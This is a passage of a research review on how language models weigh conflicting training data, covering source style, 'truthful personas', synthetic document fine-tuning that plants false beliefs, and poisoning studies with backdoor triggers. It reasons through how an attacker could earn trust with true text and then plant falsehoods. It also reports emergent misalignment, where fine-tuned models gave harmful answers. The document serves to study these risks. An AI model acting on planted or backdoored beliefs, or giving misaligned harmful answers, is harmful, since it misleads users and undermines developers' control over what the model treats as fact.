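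The order of information is another possible cause. The define-tag experiments showed that a model can learn much less from a definition when its parts come in an unhelpful order. The test statements begin with the person's name, but the novel-style example about Olivia Hamilton gives her date and place of birth before her name. The newspaper-style example also puts the birth details before the name, but the university and major after it. Li and colleagues don't report matching their templates for order or length, so one style could have an advantage on a particular fact just because its templates tend to put the name first.

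Formal text doesn't have an advantage merely by being more direct, though. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, trained Llama 3 and Gemma models on invented events. They gave some models structured fact sheets and others documents styled as news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. The fact sheets improved the models' answers least, although they stated the facts most concisely. This may be partly because the documents presented each event in several ways. The experiment had no conflicting claims and didn't test trust, but it confirms that presentation alone changes how much a model learns.

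Predictability can also have an effect of its own. For *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that appeared equally often with correct and incorrect solutions, all in the same format. In one set of experiments, he divided the probability of the correct solution by the combined probability of that solution and all the errors his program could produce. With random errors, the correct solution's share was about 55% to 57%. When a simple rule that the model could learn determined which error appeared, the share fell to between 43% and 45%, although the correct solution was still more probable than the particular error that the rule selected. Neither style nor source distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones, so the predictability of the errors was enough to lower the share.

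The facts in the biographies were random in both styles, so neither set was more predictable than the other. But a model can probably predict the standard phrases around the facts in a news report more easily than a novelist's flourishes or a misspelled word, so more of each update might go towards learning the facts. Nobody has measured how much this contributes to the preference scores.

Krestnikov also warns that comparing pairs of statements can be misleading. If a false answer can take many forms, a model that only copies the frequencies in its training data divides the probability among them, so the correct answer gets a higher probability than any one of them even though the model has no preference for it. Li and colleagues' main comparisons avoid this problem because each person has only one version of every fact in each style.

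### Agreement with the rest of the data

Li and colleagues call their own explanation the consistency-driven feature preference hypothesis. They propose that during pretraining, a model learns which features of a text are associated with agreement between that text and the rest of the data. For example, newspapers mostly agree with other sources about where a person was born, whereas novels often contain facts that appear nowhere else. When two texts later conflict, the model learns more from the one whose features were associated with agreement.

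To test the idea, they needed features the model had not seen before, so they had GPT-4 make up two sets of newspaper names. Each biography began with "According to" and one of the names. The rest of the text came from the same kind of template for both sets, so differences in style could not affect the result.

The researchers then divided the invented people into an evidence group and a test group. Each person in the evidence group had one biography from a newspaper in set A, a conflicting one from a newspaper in set B, and several others that named no newspaper and agreed with one side or the other. At a ratio of 9:1, for example, nine of these unlabelled biographies agreed with A and one agreed with B. Each person in the test group had only the two conflicting biographies. The researchers trained the model on both groups together and measured its preference score on the test group.

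When A and B had equal support, the score was close to 50%. As support shifted towards A, the score for A rose on all five facts. The model thus applied a newspaper's record on some people to claims about others. At a ratio of 9:1, the preference grew gradually and levelled off around the tenth pass through the data.

The model also came to favour the source with more support when the feature distinguishing the sources was less obvious. All the biographies now cited the same invented newspaper, Global News, with a volume number below 1,000 for source A and above 1,000 for source B. The numbers were random within those ranges, so the model could not rely on a few fixed names and had to learn something about the size of the number. A reliability signal evidently doesn't have to be a particular word or phrase.

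The position of the newspaper's name mattered, as it did with the define tags. Li and colleagues looked at the model's internal representations of the biographies, the lists of numbers it computes while processing them. Biographies from newspapers in the same set had similar representations when the name came first, but the two sets were indistinguishable when it came last. They show this only in a figure covering four newspapers, so it is weaker evidence than the scores.

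Existing preferences were also easy to change. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with newspaper and novel style in place of the invented names. With no supporting biographies, the model strongly favoured newspaper style, as before. With equal support for both styles, the score fell to about 50%. When novels had nine supporting biographies for every one that newspapers had, the model favoured novels.

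The reversal is the stronger of the two results. A score near 50% could also mean that the model had learned little about the people in the test group, but poor learning cannot make it favour novels. If the templates stayed the same, wording can't explain the reversal either, because any advantage built into the newspaper templates would still have been there. A style's wording may affect the size of a preference, but what the model has learned about how well that style agrees with other text can outweigh that effect.

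These results all come from fine-tuning. Li and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat pretraining with different data, so they have no direct evidence that the original preference for formal text arose in the same way. They did show that agreement with other documents can create such a preference, which is a good reason to think it plays a part in pretraining too. They also acknowledge that results from synthetic biographies may not apply to real data.

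### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the style comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest follow-up is *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026), which adapted Li and colleagues' method of generating biographies. Pham and colleagues trained four models, including Qwen3-4B from 2025, on contradictory facts about invented people. All their biographies imitated short Wikipedia entries, so they could not compare styles. They knew of only two notable earlier studies of conflicts within a model's training data, one of them by Li and colleagues.

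Pham and colleagues think that a model trained on contradictory facts may store the two versions separately. They tracked how certain the model's prediction was at each of its layers, which process the text one after another. A model trained on contradictory biographies became steadily more certain through most of its layers, just like a model trained on consistent ones. In the last few layers its certainty dropped, as the competing answer gained probability. If the model does store both versions, a preference score shows which one comes out ahead, and the other may still surface when a user phrases a question differently.

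Pham and colleagues also tried to switch the model's answer by altering its internal activity. This worked much less well for facts about real subjects than for facts about invented people, which is another reason not to assume the preference scores would hold for real claims.

Newer models favour formal and institutional sources when they read documents to answer a question. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found this in 13 models in *Whose Facts Win?*. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that smaller models have weaker source preferences. Both patterns resemble Li and colleagues' results, but neither is evidence about training.

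### What an imitator could gain

In one respect, Li and colleagues' experiment already tested imitation. GPT-4 produced the templates for the newspaper-style biographies and scientific reports, and the model still favoured them. Whoever writes a text controls its style and spelling, and a chatbot can now supply both at almost no cost.

How much a planted claim gains from a formal style depends on the style of the text that states the true claim. Newspaper style could give it an advantage over a true claim that appears mainly in social media posts. If the true claim appears in equally formal text, Li and colleagues' results suggest that newspaper style would only put the planted claim on equal terms, because it had no advantage over scientific reports. Since encyclopedias and news reports cover most well-known subjects, a formal style would probably help most on obscure ones.

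It is unclear whether the model gives extra weight to formal text or only gives less to casual text, because the main comparisons were between formal and casual styles, with no plain text as a baseline. The spelling comparison is easier to interpret because it tested plain, correct text against text with added errors. It suggests that a planted claim in clean prose would avoid the loss of weight that errors cause, but would gain no extra weight for being correct.

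Extra copies of a claim may matter more than its style. Krestnikov also trained models on unequal mixtures of correct and false solutions, in which all the false solutions followed one consistent rule. When 60% of the solutions were false, the model favoured the false one in 72% of pairs. At 80% false, it did so in 90% of pairs. A fairly small majority of false solutions therefore had a larger effect than newspaper style had on Llama 2 when both versions appeared equally often. However, the figures aren't directly comparable with Llama 2's preference scores, because Krestnikov's small models were learning mathematics from scratch, while Llama 2 was learning biographies.

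The experiments with invented newspapers support the earlier concern that one group could supply both a source and the text that makes it look reliable. Such an adversary doesn't need to copy a trusted source. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the supporting biographies didn't mention the newspaper, but agreeing with it about some people was enough to make the model favour its claims about others.

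The ratio of support would be much harder to control on the open web than in the experiment, where the evidence group made up a large part of the fine-tuning data and Li and colleagues decided how many biographies supported each side. Other people have written many documents about any well-known subject, and an adversary would have to outnumber those documents or make the new source agree with them.

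## Can a source earn trust with true statements and spend it on false ones?

An attacker could make a new source agree with the rest of the web by filling it with true statements and adding false ones later. The define-tag experiments suggest that this could work, because the model still learned false definitions from a tag that was right 95% of the time. But the false definitions, like the true ones, were all about who an alias was. Li and colleagues' invented newspapers likewise gained influence over the same five kinds of fact about different people.

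An attacker imitating a trusted source can easily build a record of true statements about sports results or the weather, but the planted claim might be about a vaccine. The attack then works only if the model's trust carries over from subjects on which the source was right to subjects on which the model has had no chance to check it.

### Grouping truthful authors

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose a reason why trust might carry over from one subject to another. Training text comes from many authors and outlets, which they call agents. No agent is right about everything, but the ones that are usually right tend to resemble one another, for example by writing formally and agreeing on certain facts. A model can predict text better if it learns to treat them as a group, which the researchers call a truthful persona. Given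 a new text, the model infers from the context which group the author belongs to and continues accordingly. It would then treat a source that resembled the truthful group as likely to be right, even on subjects that source had never covered.

To test this, Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on equations written by invented agents. Each equation started with a token for its agent and used an invented operator with one true and one false meaning. For example, if the true meaning was addition and the false one subtraction, a truthful agent would usually write that 3 and 2 give 5, and an untruthful agent that they give 1. The actual meanings were odder combinations of digits, chosen so that the true ones were no easier to learn than the false ones. An agent that was truthful on an operator used its true meaning more than 80% of the time, and an untruthful one less than 20%.

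The experiment used seven agents, A to G, and four operators. In the training data, A, B and C used all four operators, but D, E, F and G used only three. D used the false meanings of those three, G used the true ones, and E and F used a mix of both. The researchers then tested which answers the model predicted these four agents would give on the fourth operator.

The experiment had two versions, which differed only in how A, B and C behaved. In one version, A and B were truthful on every operator and C on none, so the data contained a truthful group. In the other, each of the three was truthful on just two operators, with little overlap, so no agent in the full set was truthful on every operator.

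With a truthful group in the data, the model predicted true answers from G and false ones from D on the unseen operator, and the results varied little over ten repetitions. Without one, its predictions showed no clear pattern, and it tended to predict false answers from G although G had the best record of the four. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the agent most similar to G, which agreed with G on two operators but used the false meaning of the fourth.

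A good record on one subject therefore carried over to an unchecked subject only when other sources in the data were right about both. This is probably true of the real web, where encyclopedias and large news organisations are mostly right about a wide range of subjects. A new source with a good record on a few of those subjects could be trusted on the others because it resembles these established sources.

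However, the model had already learned both meanings of the fourth operator from A, B and C, so it only had to predict which one G would use. That is a narrower test than whether it would learn a planted claim. Before the model answered, linear probes could recover both the true and the false answer from its internal state with 79% to 100% accuracy, compared with at most 48% for the answer to an unrelated operation. The model apparently computed both answers and selected the one that fit the agent. The define-tag results give some reason to think that a model may also learn more from the new claims of a source it predicts will be right. But no experiment described here has built up a source's record on one subject and then measured how strongly a model internalizes that source's claims about another.

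### Truthfulness across real subjects

Joshi and colleagues also looked for a truthful persona in Alpaca, a chat model from 2023. They fine-tuned it on truthful answers to 80% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and tested it on the other 164. The questions are factually unrelated, so learning that blood type doesn't influence personality doesn't help a model judge whether a single day's weather reflects the climate.

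Fine-tuning Alpaca on truthful answers raised the share of its answers that an automated judge rated truthful from 39.0% to 74.4%. Human judges' ratings rose from 31.7% to 58.0%. When the researchers trained the model on untruthful answers instead, the automated judge rated only 9.8% of its answers truthful. Training on the same number of ordinary trivia or web-search questions brought no improvement, so the gain did not come from practice at answering questions. Training on a fifth of the TruthfulQA questions worked as well as training on four fifths, which makes sense if fine-tuning mainly shifts the model towards a persona it has already learned, rather than teaching it facts one at a time.

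But the persona may have little to do with truth. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right answer, so a model could improve just by learning to contradict the question. Their results on a separate set of 83 misconceptions give this objection some support. Truthful training raised the share of answers that human judges rated truthful only from 54.2% to 59.4%, which is within the margin of error, although untruthful training lowered it to 30.7%. The researchers also acknowledge that they don't know which features define the persona or whether those features are spurious.

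If the persona depends on a formal, institutional style, a mimic can acquire it by copying that style, without publishing anything true. If it depends on agreement with known facts, the mimic needs a record of true statements, though it could easily copy these from an encyclopedia.

Later work shows that models can learn to distinguish true from false text without any help from style. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained small models on pairs of facts in which either both were correct or both were random. Noticing whether the first fact is correct makes the second easier to predict. If there are very many possible answers, this reduces the average loss on the second answer by

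$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho) \text{ bits}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of pairs that are correct. The saving is a full bit when half the pairs are correct, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the models eventually learned to separate the two kinds of pair. They memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches of training but didn't separate true from false until about batch 7,500.

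Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in Llama 3 8B, a Meta model from 2024. The correct answer was 4.55 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. This suggests that the true statements around a planted claim could affect how a model treats it, whatever the text's style. But this test used only facts about which languages people speak, and the researchers' training experiments with natural language used one kind of fact at a time. They left open whether the effect carries over from one kind of fact to another.

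The trust a source earns with true statements probably carries over only in part to its false ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that models represent truth in several ways, some common to many domains and others specific to one. Probes trained to detect truth in one domain worked in most others, but they failed on some kinds of lying, such as telling users what they want to hear. Altering the domain-specific representations changed the models' behaviour more effectively than altering the general ones. Explaining the models' behaviour by a single truthful persona is therefore too simple.

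The evidence that bad behaviour spreads between subjects is stronger. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on incorrect advice in a single field such as health or car maintenance, gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces this kind of spread in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to a small part of its internal representations that four unrelated domains shared. Blocking that part during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. These results make it more plausible that models have personas spanning many subjects, but they concern how a model behaves, not how much it learns from an outside source.

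### How far a good record reaches

The most direct test of whether trust in a source carries over to other subjects had models read about the source in a prompt. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a log of river forecasts from an invented village. One forecaster had been right in 18 weeks out of 20 and the other in 10. The models then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely various claims were when one forecaster or the other endorsed them.

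For new river forecasts, the better forecaster's endorsement counted for 15 to 41 points more than the other's. The models also judged explanations of other local events, such as a fever that returned every summer. Five of the six gave the better forecaster an advantage of 18 to 30 points when the explanation was natural, such as goat pens causing the fever. That advantage is generous, because skill at predicting river levels is weak evidence of knowing what causes a fever. When the explanation was that spirits of the burial ground caused the fever, the advantage was at most 6 points. For the sixth model, Llama 3.3 70B, the advantage hardly extended beyond river forecasts.

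Spiritual explanations started with ratings near zero, so an endorsement may have had little chance to raise them. Guan therefore repeated the test in a version of the village where spirits were real. The gap between natural and spiritual explanations remained in four of the five models that had shown it. A source's record thus seems to carry over only to subjects that a model treats as related. Because these tests gave the model the whole record, they don't show whether a record spread over thousands of training documents would carry over in the same way.

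### Falsehoods that agree with one another

If a mimic gets false claims into a model's training data, true statements elsewhere in the data may still outweigh them. This could depend on whether the false claims form a coherent falsehood, which is a set of false statements that agree with one another because they follow one rule or story.

Krestnikov tested this with 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors were random. In the other, every problem of the same type had the same error. The false rule for expanding brackets turned $a(b+c)$ into $ab+c$, so $3(2x+5)$ became $6x+5$ instead of $6x+15$.

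His main measure, mentioned earlier, is the correct solution's share of the probability:

$$\text{share} = \frac{c}{c + e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n}$$

Here $c$ is the probability of the correct solution, and $e_1$ to $e_n$ are the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that his program could have generated for the problem, including those that never appeared in training. A model that only copies the frequencies in its training data scores exactly 50%, because half the solutions there were correct. For example, it might give the correct solution a probability of 50% and each of five possible errors 10%. The correct solution would win every pairwise comparison, but its share would still be 50%.

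| Parameters | Correct solution's share against random errors | Correct solution's share against one coherent rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution had a modest advantage over random errors but none over a coherent false rule. The correct solution's share is low for smaller models because they give some probability to wrong solutions they have never seen, not because they preferred errors. The figures for the coherent rule are slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the correct one's share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

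Krestnikov has withdrawn the stronger claims in an earlier version of the paper: that a model's preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system, that coherent errors push the correct answer below chance, and that the preference for truth appears at every model size. His finding that models don't prefer the truth over coherent errors has held up better. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share against a coherent false rule stayed between 49.3% and 50.7%. When he consistently replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, turning every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo", the models preferred the true paragraph in slightly under half of the pairs.

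Coherence didn't always protect a false rule. One rule altered only the first multiplication in each problem and left the rest of the working correct. Against this rule, the correct solution's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters, which Krestnikov can't explain. He also built problems that tied the false rule to checks in other kinds of task. The models then preferred the correct solution in 60% to 71% of pairs, compared with about half without the checks. He measured only pairs in this case, but each problem type still had a consistent false rule, so the result suggests that a coherent falsehood loses its protection when it has to fit with outside facts.

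Many real falsehoods conflict with other facts. If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, maps, train journeys and histories of Paris would also have to change. A false account of a little-known company or a minor local dispute conflicts with much less. The results for isolated rules are therefore probably a better guide to obscure subjects than to well-documented ones, and an attacker who patiently imitates a trusted source would gain most from lying about the obscure ones.

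### A source name as a cue

Krestnikov's test of predictable errors, described earlier, offers a clue to what a source's name might contribute. The last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten errors appeared, and the correct solution's share fell to about 43%. When the error depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was about 49%.

The saved results don't show whether the models moved towards the false answers or only became less confident in the correct one. The correct solution also remained more probable than the error that the digit selected, so it is safer to conclude that predictable errors compete better with the correct answer, without necessarily becoming more probable than it.

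A source's name could have the same effect as the digit, though this is an inference that nobody has tested in this setting. If one outlet always tells the same false story, its name helps a model predict which of many possible falsehoods will come next. Ten outlets that each repeat a different false story might then do more damage than the same stories scattered at random, since the model could learn which story belongs to which outlet.

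But the digit was part of the problem, so it was present whenever the model had to answer, whereas users who ask about a vaccine rarely name an outlet. A model could learn that this outlet publishes the false story, just as Llama 3.1 could recite RT's article, and still leave the story out of ordinary answers. A mimic's stories may be harder to separate in this way than an openly partisan outlet's, because a lot of accurate text carries the same signals.

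### Honest accounts that cheat selectively

Some systems give sources an explicit weight, and researchers have studied in detail how to cheat them. In crowdsourcing, a company pays many workers to label the same items, such as photographs or tweets, and combines their answers. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, describe how a family of methods called truth discovery does this without knowing in advance who is reliable. One of these methods alternates between two calculations:

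$$\text{answer}_i = \frac{\sum_u w_u\, x_{u,i}}{\sum_u w_u} \qquad\qquad w_u = \log\frac{\text{total disagreement of all workers}}{\text{disagreement of worker } u}$$

Here $x_{u,i}$ is worker $u$'s answer for item $i$, and $w_u$ is that worker's weight. The accepted answer is a weighted average of the workers' answers, and a worker's disagreement is the total distance between their answers and the accepted ones. A worker responsible for 1% of all disagreement gets a weight of about 4.6, and one responsible for 10% gets about 2.3. The software recalculates the accepted answers and the weights in turn until they stop changing. Weight depends entirely on agreement with others, as it did for the define tags and the invented newspapers.

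An attacker who always gives wrong answers soon loses influence over the results, but one who is honest most of the time does not. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning* (Tahmasebian et al.) lists this as a known type of attack, in which workers answer certain tasks reliably so that the system does not rate them as unreliable, and give wrong answers to the tasks they are targeting.

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, measured how well such an attack can work against the Dawid-Skene model, a widely used method that estimates how often each worker is right. Their simulated attackers agreed with honest workers on items where they were unlikely to overturn the label, and disagreed where they had a better chance. The researchers added these attackers to real data from 64 workers who had judged whether the smiles in 2,134 photographs were genuine. When attackers made up 27%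 of the workers, they changed the accepted label on nearly half of the photographs. Two attackers, with 250 labels each, changed more than 10%. Attackers who always contradicted the others had little effect, because the model rated them as unreliable.

The same attack changed only about 2% of the labels at most in a set of 1,000 tweets. Each tweet had 20 labels from honest workers, while each photograph had about eight. Miao and colleagues did not vary this number within a dataset, so other differences may have contributed, but the extra honest labels are a likely reason. This would match the expectation that planted claims work best on subjects that few other people write about.

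Truth-discovery systems are only partly comparable to language models. A truth-discovery system calculates a weight for each crowdsourcing account and applies it to all of that account's answers, so each account has to build its own reputation. A language model keeps no such list. Whatever trust it learns attaches to features of text that many sources share, so a mimic can benefit from a reputation that others have built. But that trust may carry over to one new subject and not to another, whereas an account's weight applies in full to any item it labels.

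The attackers in the crowdsourcing study also had advantages that a poisoner would lack. In their main tests, Miao and colleagues assumed that the attackers knew the method and every honest worker's labels, so they could choose the most vulnerable items. When the attackers knew the labels for only 30% of the items, their attack changed fewer labels than it did with full knowledge, but it still beat the simpler attacks. A poisoner usually doesn't know which pages a developer will keep, how often the model will train on them or what else the training data will include on the subject.

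Finally, the operator of a crowdsourcing system can recover from an attack much more easily than the developer of a language model. Each item has several answers in the same format, so once the operator identifies a dishonest account, the software can remove its answers and recalculate the results from the rest with little computation. Many claims on the web have no competing version that a model could compare them with. If a trusted source turns out to have lied, the developer can leave it out of the next training run, but its earlier claims may remain in the current model's weights.

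## Does a planted claim take hold better when its documents look credible?

The most direct test of this kind of imitation found no benefit from citing respected institutions. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) produced versions of thousands of documents supporting a false claim, citing famous institutions, invented ones or none. The model answered as if the claim were true about equally often whichever version it was trained on. A version in everyday language worked less well on some measures. The experiment gave the model no evidence of whether the cited sources were reliable, so any extra trust had to come from what it had learned about such institutions in pretraining.

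### Synthetic document fine-tuning

The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning, which further trains a model on many generated documents that all present a chosen claim as true. They studied it as a possible safety tool, because developers may want to control what a model treats as fact. It also resembles what a poisoner could do with unlimited text.

Each claim starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it is true. One false claim is that financial traders unconsciously prefer prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. Its description credits the discovery to a Dr. Elena Marconi and cites an analysis of 14 million trades by the "Oxford Financial Mathematics Institute". A language model then writes 40,000 documents set in that world, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks, averaging about 500 tokens each. The researchers mix these with 40,000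 ordinary web pages and fine-tune a model on the mixture. Their main model is Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

They planted 24 false claims of four kinds.

| Kind of claim | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | A failed uprising against Syria's President Assad in December 2024 was swiftly crushed | Nothing the model has seen |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected an offer from the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of the event |
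| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science |

Slocum and colleagues measure what they call belief, which is how far a planted claim works like ordinary knowledge. This is close to internalization as defined earlier. The simplest measure is an open question about the subject. A second language model judges whether the answer fits the true or the false version, and the researchers discard unclear answers. Another measure is a multiple-choice question with one option for each version. In a harder test called Context Comparison, the model reads full descriptions of the true and the false world and picks the more likely one.

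Other tests involve the claim only indirectly. For example, a model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write software for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's equipment costs.

The planted claims usually passed these tests, except for some of the blatant falsehoods. The models also mostly stuck to the claims through a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Larger models took in the claims at least as well as smaller ones. A version of the method that used conversations instead of documents worked especially well on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models from 2025.

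### The same documents with other names

For the credibility experiment, the researchers had Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, rewrite the finished documents in four ways while changing as little else as possible.

| Rewritten version | Effect on belief |
|---|---|
| Well-known and credible people and institutions | No difference |
| Believable invented people and institutions | No difference |
| No affiliations or other marks of credibility | No difference |
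| Everyday words in place of technical language | Lower on some measures, especially Context Comparison |

Slocum and colleagues show the scores in a graph and report no "strong effects" from changing the names, so a small difference remains possible.

The version without affiliations provides a baseline that the comparisons of formal and casual text lacked. Documents citing well-known institutions did no better than documents citing nobody, which suggests that the prestigious names didn't help the claim take hold. However, no version attributed the claim to a source with a bad reputation, such as a conspiracy site, so the experiment can't show whether names have no effect at all or whether a disreputable one would weaken the claim's effect.

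The effect of everyday language is harder to interpret. It fits Li and colleagues' finding that models favour formal text. But the descriptions in Context Comparison are highly technical, so their wording is closer to the original documents than to the simplified ones, which could have produced the difference. The simplified documents were also often more generic, so they may have lost useful detail along with the technical tone. The researchers say they can't tell which change mattered.

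### Documents labelled as false

A model that discounts unreliable text should learn little from a document labeled as false. Slocum and colleagues tested this by adding a notice to the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and designed to make language models believe something false. A second version of the notice also identified the untrue parts, and a third described the text as "a fake document from Makebelievistan". These warnings weakened belief in the blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible claims.

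When the researchers asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily identified the warning notice and said the documents were false. They suggest that during training the model either doesn't use this ability or uses it and still learns the content as true.

The model repeated the claim when answering ordinary questions, even though every false document carried a notice and the model could have learned to expect the claim only after one. This is stronger evidence than the results with names that the model doesn't discount claims from documents that look unreliable, because a warning is a far clearer sign of unreliability than a missing affiliation.

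One training setup did keep the claims out of the model's ordinary answers. The researchers trained the model on conversations that opened with an instruction describing the claim as false and telling the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer answered as if the claim were true. They think the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it usually answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents was less effective, although it still kept the model from believing the blatant falsehoods.

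Obvious signs of machine writing also made little difference. Before fine-tuning, Llama rated the documents on most subjects as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as those with a warning, but it still learned from them.

### Agreement, directness and variety

Slocum and colleagues tested what did matter by starting with deliberately poor documents. These contradicted the description of the false world in places, supported it only vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude correct one kind of fault at a time. Removing contradictions and stating the claim more directly each strengthened belief substantially, while making the documents more realistic helped much less.

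Agreement between documents could matter even if the model didn't trust consistent documents more. If some documents give the baking temperature for cakes as 450°F and others as 400°F, their training updates partly cancel, and the claim gets less support from the same amount of text. This would be enough to explain the result, and it fits Krestnikov's finding that coherent errors compete better with the truth than random ones.

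The variety of the documents affected how widely the model used a claim. The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every text was a paraphrase of the original description. Training on more varied documents hardly changed performance on direct questions, but models did much better on indirect tasks, such as the bakery estimate.

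A claim can appear firmly planted when a model is asked about it directly but have little influence elsewhere. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained each of eight models on 1,000 statements per false fact, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In direct comparisons, the models favoured the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. The researchers then used each model's yes-or-no answers to pick the capital from eight cities in a guessing game. The false capital came up only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did after matching training on true statements. A test of whether credible-looking documents plant a claim better could therefore miss differences in how a model uses the claim if it relied only on direct questions.

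A claim's prior plausibility to the model also mattered. Before any fine-tuning, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability Llama gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. This probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between the 24 claims on most measures, so the claim itself affected learning far more than the source a document cited.

### How many documents it takes

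Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 million to 5 million tokens. More documents than that mainly strengthened belief in the blatant falsehoods and raised scores on Context Comparison. For more plausible claims, training many times on a smaller set of documents worked almost as well.

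These numbers are much higher than the 250 documents in the poisoning study by Anthropic and its British partners, mentioned near the beginning. For that study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each with the trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

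With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked on models of every size tested, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The researchers found the same dependence on the number of documents in two other attacks, one in which a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and one in which a trigger planted during fine-tuning made a model comply with harmful requests.

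These results for triggers may not apply to beliefs. A trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so the model learns no other response to it. A false claim about a well-known subject competes with all the true documents about that subject, and a larger dataset usually contains more of them. The number of documents needed to plant such a claim may therefore grow with the dataset, even if the number needed for a trigger does not. A nearly constant number is more plausible for a subject that almost nobody writes about. Souly and colleagues didn't test either case.

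In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested triggers and beliefs. They pretrained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained them further into chatbots. Poisoning 0.001% of the data was enough to make the chatbots produce gibberish after a trigger. They tested beliefs only with 0.1% of the data poisoned, using 50 false factual comparisons and 50 preferences between competing products. The poisoned chatbots became consistently more likely to favour the planted answer on questions they had not trained on. One stated that Texas is slightly smaller than California and invented areas for both states to support the claim.

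Beliefs may be easier to plant than the contrast between 0.1% and 0.001% suggests, because the 0.1% covered 100 comparisons at once. If Zhang and colleagues divided the poisoned text evenly, each comparison received about 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens. Belief began to appear at roughly that amount in Slocum and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. But Zhang and colleagues used an easier test, in which the false answer only had to be more probable than the true one. They also didn't look for the smallest amount that would work.

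There is some evidence that misinformation can make a model harmful without a trigger, even at 0.001% of the training data. NYU Langone, an academic medical centre in New York, describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which replacing that share with medical misinformation significantly increased the risk of medical harm. But a general increase in risk doesn't show how firmly the model learned any particular claim.

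| Experiment | What the researchers planted | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents worked, 100 did not |
| Zhang and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.001% of the data |
| Zhang and colleagues, pretraining | False comparisons and product preferences, no trigger | 0.1% of the data for 100 comparisons |
| Slocum and colleagues, fine-tuning | Detailed false claims, no trigger | Usually 2,000 to 10,000 documents per claim |

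### False claims mixed with true ones

*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) varied how much true text about the subject appeared alongside the false text, which none of the experiments above did. The researchers took Qwen2.5 models from 2024, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, and trained them further using continued pretraining, the method developers use to update an existing model with new text. The training data covered 52 simple facts, such as which animal runs fastest, and the researchers varied the share of passages that gave the wrong answer. The passages came in five styles, including encyclopedia entries, news reports and social media posts.

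| Share of passages with the wrong answer | How often the models gave that answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% to 9% |
| 50% | 27% to 33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, with a maximum of about 64% |

About 25% to 35% of answers were ambiguous for most proportions of false text. With equal numbers of true and false passages, the models gave the wrong answer only about a third of the time, presumably because they had already learned the right one. The share of false text had a very large effect, but the names in Slocum and colleagues' documents had no noticeable effect.

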